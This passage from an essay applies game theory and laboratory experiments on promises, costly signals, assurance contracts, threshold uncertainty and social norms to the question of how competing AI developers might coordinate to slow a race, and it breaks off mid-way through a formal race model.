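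Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would "do a good deal" to get the hunters to hunt the stag. Farrell had earlier suggested that it might matter whether a player chooses its move before or after sending a message. He found Aumann's criticism compelling when the choice comes first. If the message comes first, the player may still be undecided, and a promise that the other side seems likely to believe gives the player a reason to keep it.

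Talk can still be credible when the speaker is mildly tempted to exaggerate, but it can't be as precise. Farrell and Rabin describe a result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which a speaker would like to seem somewhat better than it is, but not enormously better. The listener can't trust an exact figure, because the speaker would exaggerate it slightly. But the listener may be able to trust a choice between a few broad descriptions, because moving up to the next one would exaggerate more than the speaker wants to. So a developer with some reason to overstate its caution might be believable when it calls a model "high risk" or "low risk", but not when it puts the risk at 3%.

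### Experiments with promises

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested cheap talk in a game where two players each chose between a safe option, which earned 800 points whatever the other did, and a risky one, which earned 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The trust threshold was 80%, meaning that the risky option had the higher expected payoff only if the other player was more than 80% likely to choose it. Aumann's objection doesn't apply to this game, because a player who planned to choose the safe option had nothing to gain by misleading the other.

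Charness reports that without messages, no pair reached the better outcome in the second half of the experiment's 22 rounds. The share rose to 53% when one player could announce an intention and to 90% when both could. Each player in a game like this worries that the other will play safe, and a second announcement removes a doubt that remains after only one. Cooper and colleagues found that in a different kind of game, one with a cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped but two-way messages did not always reduce failures to coordinate.

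Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) then tested the objection in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*. At the University of Manchester, 160 volunteers played ten rounds on computers, with a new anonymous partner each round. Some played the game just described. Others played a version in which the safe option paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if the partner also played safe, so a player who meant to play safe now wanted the partner to take the risk. Where messages were allowed, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose ___" before choosing.

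Players promised to take the risk about equally often in the two games, but they kept their word far less often in the second. When both had promised, both followed through 93% of the time in the first game (137 of 148 cases) and 25% in the second (32 of 130). Given how the others behaved, the most profitable strategy in the second game was to promise to take the risk and then play safe. The small change in payoffs also raised the trust threshold from 80% to 87.5%, which could explain some of the difference, but probably not much, since people played the two games almost identically when they couldn't send messages.

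Charness reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His 252 participants, mostly students in Barcelona, played stag hunts in which the objection applies, with trust thresholds ranging from 2/3 (as in the developers' assurance game) to 7/8. In each pair, one player marked an intended choice on a slip of paper that went to the other. Of the 315 promises to cooperate, 282 led both players to cooperate. The result hardly varied with the threshold.

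He ran two further conditions. In one, the sender had to choose a move before writing the message, and the receiver knew it. In the other, the players faced a prisoner's dilemma, to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. The table compares both experiments. "Promises kept" is the share of promises to cooperate whose senders did cooperate.

| Experiment | Trust threshold | Promises kept | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
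|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, objection does not apply | 80% | 87% | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, objection applies | 87.5% | 45% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, promise before choice | 67% to 87.5% | 94% | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, promise after choice | About 85% | 57% | 13% | 38% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | None | 10% | Not tested | 2% |

Where players kept their promises more often than the threshold required, their partners did better by believing them, and cooperation became established. Where they kept them less often, their partners did better by playing safe. Either pattern can sustain itself, because people have reason to keep a promise if they expect others to believe it and reason to break it if they don't. This is why the same kind of game can have such different results in Manchester and Barcelona.

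The exact payoffs don't explain the disagreement. When Charness gave his own participants the payoffs from the second Manchester game, every sender promised to cooperate, and both players cooperated in 101 of 120 cases. He suggests that the results may differ because his messages went one way and on paper, while the Manchester messages went both ways and by computer, or because the two groups of students had different expectations of one another. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2009) found that when inexperienced players reason only a few steps ahead, two-way messages improve payoffs in some games and lower them in others. In *Communication in Games*, a survey of the experiments, Agranov finds that one-way messages work well in symmetric stag hunts, while the results for two-way messages vary more between studies.

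The condition in which the choice came before the message may be the most instructive for developers. In that condition, some of Charness's groups of six cooperated in every round, while in others cooperation broke down completely. On his strictest statistical test, the results were no different from those without messages. A company that promises restraint after setting its release schedule and committing its computing budget is in a similar position, so its rivals have more reason to ask whether the promise could still affect anything.

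Credible messages don't guarantee cooperation either. In a third Manchester game, Clark and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a player who meant to play safe wanted the partner to play safe too. Players then had no reason to lie, and they generally kept their agreements. But about half of the announcements were of the safe option, and players mostly ended up choosing it. The safe outcome paid 900 and the better one paid 1,000, and few players seem to have thought the difference worth the risk. Developers that regard an ordinary race as nearly as good as mutual restraint might likewise honestly tell each other that they will race.

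### When people can really talk

In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, written promises had almost no effect on cooperation, as the theory predicts. But a much larger body of research finds that communication raises cooperation in games where each player does better by defecting. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that a model of pure self-interest usually failed to fit the results, especially on the role of language in encouraging cooperation. Across this literature, letting people meet and talk raises the cooperation rate by about 40 percentage points on average.

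*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation, using standard deviations to compare studies with different scales. The average effect was large, at 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a typical participant who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

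A newer and much larger analysis had similar results. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, used six decades of experiments with prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games (in which each member of a group decides how much to pay towards something that benefits everyone) to compare nine features of the experiments' design. Allowing people to communicate and allowing rewards and punishments increased cooperation the most. Evidence for an effect of group size was inconsistent.

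How players could communicate explains much of the gap between these results and Charness's. Charness's players could only tick a box. Agranov reports that in social dilemmas, communication has little or no effect when players can state only what they intend to do, whereas free-form written messages help and talking face to face helps most. In a related game about trusting a partner with money, messages that players wrote themselves persuaded some partners to trust them, but a ready-made "I promise to choose Roll" did not.

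It is less clear what people get from a real conversation. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* compares three explanations. People who meet may feel closer to each other, be able to judge whether the other person is cooperative, or make promises they would dislike breaking. Promises were important in that experiment, but they did not account for the largest part of the effect.

The payoffs can include a dislike of breaking one's word. Suppose that Alder and Birch are in the prisoner's dilemma, with c = 12, and that each would lose 3 by racing after promising restraint. Racing alone is then worth 9 instead of 12, and mutual racing 1 instead of 4. Mutual restraint is still worth 10, so the game becomes an assurance game with a trust threshold of 1/2. Farrell and Rabin similarly say that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if it were a coordination game, in which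 they want to cooperate if the other player does.

If that is right, a conversation between executives could do more than a published pledge, which is closer to the ticked box. But it would leave out everyone who wasn't in the room. Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) studied groups in which only some members could talk. People inclined to consider others cooperated more even if they had not taken part in the discussion, but self-interested people cooperated only if they had. These results suggest that talks should include the company that most needs persuading.

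### Paying to be believed

A developer whose promise isn't convincing on its own can back it with a costly signal, an act that is credible because a party with other intentions would not find it worth doing. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous with the example of education, which can reveal a worker's ability if less able workers would not find the same qualification worth the effort and money.

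Suppose that Alder, with the assurance-game payoffs, publicly gives up something worth 5 to it before the race begins, for example by cancelling a profitable product launch. If it then raced, it would get at most 8 − 5 = 3. It could have got at least 4 by racing without the sacrifice, so a company that planned to race would not have made the sacrifice. If both companies hold back, Alder ends up with 5, which is better than the 4 from mutual racing. Birch can therefore conclude that Alder intends to hold back, and Birch does best by holding back as well. Any sacrifice between 4 and 6 would work.

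The same sacrifice does not work if Birch suspects that Alder has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A company with c = 12 could give up 5, race against a rival that trusted it and come out with 7. Only a sacrifice above 8 would deter such a company, but a sincere one would give up no more than 6 because it has less to gain from being believed.

Alder needs to take an action that would make a racer lose more than a company that keeps its word. Letting outside inspectors watch its training runs might be one. A developer that is holding back would lose some privacy and staff time, worth perhaps 1. One that is secretly racing would lose the advantage of racing and its reputation when the inspectors reported it, a loss that might easily be 9.

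A rival can learn from a costly signal only if it can check that the company made the sacrifice and would not have made it anyway. A company that postpones a model because the model doesn't work yet has given up nothing. Inspectors need enough access to find any secret project.

Experiments give some support to the idea that paying helps. Charness describes one by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil in which people bid at auction for the right to play a group coordination game. Play moved strongly towards the best outcome, which never happened without the auction. A player who has paid a high price presumably expects a high return, and everyone else can see that. But an auction also selects the people who were already most optimistic, which may explain some of the improvement.

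### I will if you will

A developer that will hold back only if others do can say so with a conditional commitment, a promise to act in a stated way if a stated condition holds. Some AI companies' safety policies contain clauses of this kind.

A conditional promise without a penalty is still cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin imagine two firms that dominate a market, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They read this as an offer to hold back until the other firm cheats, and then to compete as before. The offer is self-committing if the firms care enough about future profits. It isn't self-signalling, because a firm that planned to cheat would also like its rival to hold back for a while. And if both firms make the offer but neither moves first, both can go on competing and truthfully say they have kept their word, since the condition was never met.

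An assurance contract removes this weakness by making the promises binding only once enough parties have joined. A crowdfunding site, for example, takes backers' money only if a project reaches its target. Some US states have likewise agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the states in the agreement hold a majority of all electoral votes.

Suppose that Alder and Birch would both race without a contract, and that a neutral party offers them one that takes effect only if both sign. If Birch signs, Alder gets 10 by signing and 4 by refusing. If Birch refuses, Alder gets 4 either way. Signing therefore can't leave Alder worse off. This is true even in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that the penalty for breaking the contract is more than the 2 that a signatory would gain by racing against a rival that held back. In 1998 the economist Alexander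 Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to those who signed if too few others do, so that signing is better than refusing whatever the others do.

With more companies, a contract has to set how many must sign before it takes effect. If a contract among five developers needs all five, one developer that sees no danger can block it. If it needs only four, each developer has some reason to let the others sign and then race against them while the contract holds them back. The problem is worst when one reckless developer alone could cause the disaster the contract is meant to prevent.

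A contract of this kind needs a public record of who has signed, which is easy to keep, and a definition of holding back that an outsider can apply. An inspector could in principle verify "no training run above a stated amount of computing power before a stated date", but not "appropriate caution". The contract also needs a court or some other body willing to impose the penalty, and competition law may stand in the way. Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law discourages even cheap talk between competitors about prices, and an agreement to delay products can look much like the two firms' agreement to cut output.

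### Small steps

Developers can also build trust in small steps. In the 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this approach for reducing tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. One side would announce a small concession, make it, and invite the other to respond before going further.

Suppose the race between Alder and Birch has ten equal stages, each with a tenth of the original assurance-game payoffs. Alder considers two plans. It can race in every stage, or it can hold back in the first stage and keep holding back only as long as Birch does. It thinks Birch is also following one of these plans, and it gives the second plan probability p.

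- If both follow the cooperative plan, Alder gets 1 in each stage, or 10 in all.
- If Alder holds back and Birch races, Alder gets nothing in the first stage and then 0.4 in each of the other nine, or 3.6 in all.
- If Alder races against a cooperative Birch, it gets 0.8 once and then 0.4 nine times, or 4.4 in all.
- If both race throughout, Alder gets 4.

Holding back is the better plan if 10p + 3.6(1 − p) is greater than 4.4p + 4(1 − p), which is true when p is above 1/15, compared with 2/3 in the all-or-nothing game. A developer that thinks its rival will probably race can still have reason to hold back and find out, because it ends up only 0.4 worse off if the rival does race.

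The reduction depends on each company seeing what the other did in one stage before the next begins. If Birch could race in secret for five stages, Alder would risk half of what it risked in the original game. The stages must also be roughly equal in importance. If almost all of the prize depends on the last stage, good conduct in the first nine is weak evidence of what a company will do in the tenth. With prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, each company also does best by racing in the last stage, whatever happened before. Because both expect this, they have less reason to hold back in the stage before it, and so on back to the start. Small steps therefore work better in an open-ended relationship than in a race with a known finish.

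### From students to companies

The players in these experiments earned about $10 in Barcelona and £8 in Manchester, and they played anonymously, knowing they would soon have a different partner. Frontier developers are few, publicly known, and deal with each other repeatedly, which should make their promises more believable. Charness expects reputation to help outside the laboratory, and Farrell and Rabin note that an offer to hold back becomes self-signalling if the punishment for cheating leaves the cheat worse off than if the two sides had never begun to cooperate. In the assurance game, a developer that deceives its rival gets 8 instead of 4. If it expects to lose more than the extra 4 later, through lost trust or retaliation, it has no reason to make a promise it doesn't mean.

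Experiments on price-fixing come closer to the developers' situation, because the players act as firms that meet repeatedly and could all profit by competing less. Price-fixing is a strange model for safety because it harms customers, but the firms have much the same problem trusting one another. In the studies that Agranov surveys, announcements of future prices had small and usually temporary effects, while free conversation among all the firms raised prices substantially. Prices tended to fall in rounds when the firms could not talk. In one set of experiments, announcements raised prices only when there were two sellers with identical costs, while free conversation also raised them when there were more sellers or their costs differed.

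There are more than two frontier developers, and they are far from identical. Inequality may be a serious obstacle, since leading and trailing companies do not gain equally from a pause. Agranov ran a stag hunt in which only one of the players stood to gain from moving to the better outcome, and talk had much less effect in that game.

The experiments also involve individuals, who carry out their own decisions, whereas a company's promise may come from a chief executive whose board, investors or product teams want something else. Suppose Birch is 90% sure that Alder's chief executive is sincere, but only 70% sure that a sincere chief executive would get their way. Birch should then put p at no more than about 63%, which is below the 2/3 it needs. Internal disagreement can also help, if employees who take the promise seriously are prepared to resign or speak out when the company breaks it.

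The size of the prize is the hardest difference to assess. Multiplying every payoff by a million does not change the trust threshold, so larger stakes turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma only if they make racing alone more attractive than mutual restraint. But the discomfort of breaking a promise, which may explain much of the cooperation among students, is unlikely to grow in proportion to the money. In the example above, a loss of 3 outweighed a temptation of 2. If the temptation is billions of dollars, an executive's conscience is a much less reliable deterrent than a loss that grows with the prize, such as a fine set as a share of revenue.

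## Does learning of a shared danger, or of others' concern, increase cooperation?

In the experiments on promises, players could win a bigger prize by trusting one another, but developers who want to slow down are trying to avoid a disaster. Economists and psychologists have studied that problem with games in which a group must pay to prevent a loss, usually with climate change in mind. In a separate set of studies, researchers told people how many others shared their views and then measured how those people acted.

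### A loss that falls on everyone

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put people into groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone chose whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, they all kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing all of what they had left, depending on the group.

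Meeting the target costs an average of €20 per member and leaves each with an average of €20. When the risk is 10%, a group that pays nothing expects to keep €36 per member, so it has little reason to pay. At 50% it expects to keep €20 per member, the same as if it pays. At 90% it expects to keep only €4 per member, and a member who expects the others to pay €100 between them does best to add the last €20.

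*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people contributed more when the risk was high, but that most groups narrowly missed the target, so they gave up most of the money needed and still faced the loss. All the players knew about the danger and had good reason to avert it together, but even when the risk was 90%, only about half of the groups succeeded, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

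Groups are more likely to avoid a shared loss when members can tell each other what they plan to contribute. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment that Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues published in 2011. In each group of six, three players had to pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing, which left the group divided into poor and rich. Once everyone could choose freely, the rich went on paying much less than the poor. In other groups, players could announce in rounds 4 and 7 how much they planned to pay in total by the end. The pledges were not binding, but the groups that made them were much more likely to avoid the loss. The rich used their pledges to offer to make up for what the poor could no longer afford, and the poor trusted them to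 do it.

A leading AI developer may resemble the rich players, since it can withstand a delay that would ruin a company already behind. If so, its offer to give up more than its share could help more than a call for everyone to give up the same amount.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later experiment with a shared risk, in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and how they expected things to go. The improvement came from players who were already inclined to cooperate. Communication made them less likely to give up once the group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behavior of genuine free riders.

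In all of these games the players learned about the danger from the rules. The researchers varied how likely the loss was, or whether people could talk, so the results don't show what happens when a group that was unaware of a danger finds out about it. An earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Groups of six students could pay into a pool that funded a newspaper advertisement about the climate, and every second group first received a written account from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology of the state of climate research. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reports that the informed groups paid more. Players also paid substantially more when they did so under a pseudonym that the others would recognise in a second game, where a good reputation was valuable.

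### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Climate negotiators have tried to agree on a limit, such as 2 °C of warming, beyond which the damage would become catastrophic, but nobody knows where that limit is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much this uncertainty matters.

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The group could buy only 100 cheap chips, so it also needed 50 expensive ones to reach 150. An equal share was 15 chips each. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal amount. Everyone saw these figures and knew they were not binding.

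Students in other groups bought their chips without knowing the size of the loss, the number of chips needed, or both. A computerised spinning wheel then chose each unknown value, from €10 to €20 for the loss and from 100 to 200 for the chips needed.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal for the group | Average pledges, added up | Chips the group bought | Students who bought at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
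|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| Chips needed | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 25% | 0 of 10 |

Groups in the experiment contributed no less when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it sharply reduced contributions. Groups that didn't know how many chips they needed to prevent the catastrophe proposed and pledged more than the others, then contributed about half as many. In a follow-up questionnaire, students said they had chosen their proposals to get others to contribute.

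The value of a single chip explains the difference. Suppose the group needs 150 chips and has 149. Whoever buys the last one pays €1, gets €0.05 back and saves €15. If the number needed is instead equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, so no self-interested player would pay €1 for it. But the chip is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 to the group. Everyone would gain if all of them bought chips, yet each player does better by leaving it to the others. Uncertainty about the number needed has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the danger is as large as before and everybody knows about it.

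Cooperation should therefore break down once the uncertain range is too wide. A chip is worth its price to the buyer if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, is at least €1, so the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

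| Chips needed | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. With a slightly wider range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of the earlier paper exactly, so the two papers seem to share those groups and are not fully independent. The pledging procedure was the same throughout, but the range affected whether students had a reason to keep their pledges once the others believed them. Farrell and Rabin call pledges that meet this condition self-committing.

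Later experiments broadly confirm this pattern. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* that every group succeeded when it knew the target, and that groups generally did worse when the target was uncertain. They did worst when players didn't know how likely each possible target was. Groups coped better with uncertainty if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

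Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information partway through a game could help groups avoid a loss. Their 240 participants in Western Australia played in groups of six for ten rounds, and each player had $40. Some groups knew they had to contribute $120 in total to avoid the loss. The others knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range to either $84–$156 or $108–$132. The vaguer warning had no effect. The more precise one led players to contribute much more in the second half and more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss compared with no warning, though not reliably.

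Hurlstone, White and Newell then ran a larger experiment, with 750 people in groups of five, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. When the target averaged half of the group's money, groups that were uncertain about the target paid in about as much as groups that knew it. Uncertainty reduced payments only when the target averaged three-quarters of the money. Some groups learned halfway through that the danger was closer than they had thought. They then paid in more, which may have made them more likely to reach the original target, but they were often too late to reach the new one.

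An uncertain threshold still seems to encourage more cooperation than none. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in another of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, people contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold and the damage grew gradually.

### Is AI risk of this kind?

AI looks like the worst case in these experiments in one respect, because nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe or how much testing would prevent one. Developers also disagree about the probabilities, whereas students facing a range of 100 to 200 chips knew that every value was equally likely. If the laboratory results carry over, telling developers that a catastrophic threshold exists at some unknown point should lead to ambitious statements but much less restraint.

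But the width of the uncertainty matters only in relation to the size of the loss. The breaking point of 15.8 chips comes from dividing the €15 loss by €0.95, the net price of an expensive chip. If the loss were €95, the breaking point would be 100 chips, and even the range of 100 to 200 would leave the students in an assurance game. A company that expects a catastrophe to destroy it and everyone who works there might therefore have reason to hold back despite great uncertainty about when the danger begins. No experimenter can impose a loss like that on students, so this extrapolation rests on theory alone. It also assumes that the company expects its own restraint to lower the risk noticeably. If the company expects a rival to build the dangerous model anyway, it gains nothing by holding back.

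The chips also differ from AI safety in that they add up, so nine students can make up for a tenth who buys none. If a single reckless developer could cause the disaster, no amount of care by the others would compensate. Even so, in both of the groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, the cause was one student who bought far fewer chips than promised.

Precise evidence should help more than general alarm. If a test showed that models of a certain kind can already help an amateur make a dangerous weapon, developers would learn how near the danger is, roughly as Hurlstone's groups did from the precise warning. Developers could also set a line of their own by agreeing to stop when a model passes a particular test. They would then know where the line was and could see who had crossed it. However, crossing it would carry no automatic penalty, whereas the students who fell short of 150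 chips automatically lost €15. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that a treaty has to create a penalty where nature doesn't provide a clear enough one. Their example is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

### A race between two companies

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed the laboratory experiment that most closely resembles an AI race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them, and 340 people completed the task. Each played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of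 ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices carried a risk of a setback that would wipe out the player's earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the pair. After each round, players saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

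Participants chose unsafe development in 56% of the decisions analysed whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90%. The researchers added a version with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model, and participants in that version chose unsafe development in 64% of decisions. The difference is statistically significant but small, given that the risk was six to nine times lower. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

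At the 90% setting, two players who always chose unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose safe. One reason so many took the risk may be that a single unsafe round could greatly increase a player's earnings. In a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses safe, one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. Even at the 90% setting, that round adds only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. Real companies may face the same temptation if cutting a few tests is enough to release first.

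The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In one of the paper's simpler analyses, the odds of a participant choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. This analysis was exploratory, and Domingos and Han warn against reading the link as cause and effect. Some pairs may have contained two reckless people. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the link was less than half as strong as in the comparable main analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

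The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, but the main analysis shows this clearly only after rounds in which both players had chosen the safe one, and even then the effect was significant in one version and not in another. After rounds in which the participant had chosen the unsafe option, the estimates pointed the other way, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

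The experiment provides limited evidence about shared danger, because each player bore only the risk created by their own choices. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback. Participants also couldn't communicate, so they had no way to promise restraint or say they were worried. The experiment does suggest that personal risk does little to restrain people when someone else might win. It also suggests that letting companies see one another's conduct could make them either more or less careful, since players tended to copy the caution or corner-cutting they saw in a rival.

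### Learning that others are concerned

A developer may believe in the danger but misjudge how many others do. This mistake, called pluralistic ignorance, is common, and several studies have tried to correct it.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied married men in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say over whether their wives did. They invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh to sessions of 30 people from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in their session had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low, although the average participant knew 15 of the other 29.

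Half of the men then learned the true figure. At the end, each man could either take an online gift card or sign his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Among those who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the job service. Seeing the figure raised that share by 9 percentage points. The increase came from the men who had guessed too low. Their sign-up rate rose by more than half, from 21%, while the rate among men who had not underestimated their neighbours did not change, as one would expect if the corrected belief was responsible.

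Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Those who had seen the figure still believed that more of their neighbours supported women's work. By the husbands' own reports, their wives were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (up 10 percentage points from 6%) and to have had an interview (up 5 points from 1%). More of the wives also had such a job, but the increase was not statistically significant, possibly because the sample was too small.

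A second experiment measured behavior more directly. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of them, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Among women who weren't told this, 18% chose the mall job and 15% turned up to do it. The information raised the share who chose the job by 15 percentage points and the share who turned up by 11.

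Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, surveyed 8,000 American adults. They found that 79% thought people in the US should try to fight global warming, but the average estimate of that share was 61%. In an experiment, 6,000 of the respondents each divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and the researchers carried out the decisions of a random few. People who first learned the 79% figure gave $16 more, and those who instead learned that 62% of Americans were trying to fight global warming gave $12 more. These increases, of 6.3% and 4.7%, are modest, and people made their decisions within minutes of reading the information. Support for climate policies also rose.

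Follow-up research has mostly confirmed that people misjudge one another. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked male and female students in Riyadh two of the original Saudi questions and found largely the same underestimation, although questions about how a mother's work affects her family produced markedly different patterns. Andre and colleagues say that their later global survey found people underestimating others' willingness to pay for climate action almost everywhere. These surveys measure only beliefs, so they don't show how reliably correcting a belief changes behaviour, but Andre and colleagues cite field experiments in which people changed their energy or water use after learning about their neighbours' use.

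A developer that sees little danger can keep all the others racing, so it matters whether people who aren't concerned respond to learning that others are. The evidence is mildly encouraging. Climate sceptics responded more strongly than other Americans to both kinds of information. Learning that most Americans were trying to act closed 27% of the $142 gap in donations between those who believed in human-caused climate change and those who did not. The estimated effect on sign-ups was also large among the 65 Saudi men who had opposed women's work, but the group was too small to be confident. The free riders, by contrast, ignored their group's messages. The difference could be that a sceptic doubts the problem, whereas a free rider may accept it and prefer that others contribute.

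### From neighbours to rivals

None of these people was in a race. A Saudi man who signed his wife up gave up a gift card worth the same whatever his neighbours chose, and donors to the climate charity lost only what they gave. A developer that holds back loses far more if its rival doesn't do the same. It needs to know that its rival will act, whereas the Saudi men needed to know only that their neighbours would not disapprove. Privately correcting one company's beliefs doesn't tell it whether its rival will act.

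The two cases also differ in how many people must change their minds. Nine more sign-ups among every hundred men is worthwhile because each one helps a family, whatever the other men do. Suppose instead that five developers must all hold back, that they decide independently, and that new information raises each one's chance of holding back from 23% to 32%. The chance that all five hold back is still only about 0.3%. A shift of this size would matter more if the developers decided in sequence and each could see that the one before had held back.

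Employees of AI companies resemble the Saudi men more closely than the companies do. An engineer who privately wants a slower pace may stay quiet because her colleagues seem untroubled, and speaking up would lower their opinion of her whatever a rival company did. In another Saudi survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found that men who rarely discussed women's work with friends and relatives badly misjudged other men's views, while those who discussed it often were nearly right. An anonymous poll of a company's staff, with the results shared with everyone, could correct the same mistake. The poll would be more likely to get staff to voice concern within the company than to slow its next model, unless they could then persuade their managers that rivals would slow down too.

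## When does information slow an AI race, and when does it speed it up?

The people in those experiments learned about a danger or about one another's opinions. A company in a race also wants to know how far along its rivals are, how careful they are, and whether they will stop if it does. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of what happens when players learn such things, and their results seem at first to conflict. In some models, developers take fewer risks when they know more about each other, and in others they take more.

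Models of this kind show what calculating players would do if the models' assumptions held, but they are not evidence of how any real company behaves. Comparing the assumptions still shows why the results differ, and therefore when to expect information to help.

### A race in which the best score wins

Much of this work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

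The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so capability counts for more than recklessness when µ is large.

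Suppose that Alder and Birch are the only teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. Their choices depend on what they know:

- **Neither knows any capability, including its own.** Cutting safety would raise a team's chance of winning too little to justify the extra risk. Both choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.
- **Each knows only its own capability.** Each sets its safety at half its capability, so a weak team cuts corners to keep up. The stronger team always wins, and the danger is greatest when both are weak. The risk is 1/3.
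- **Both know both capabilities.** The leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead. If Alder is 0.4 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.6, Birch can win by cutting its own to just under 0.2, which gives it nearly a 20% chance of success instead of nothing. If Alder chooses 0.4, Birch would have to abandon safety altogether to win, so it has nothing to gain. The risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

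For n teams with full information, and µ at least as large as e, the risk of disaster is:
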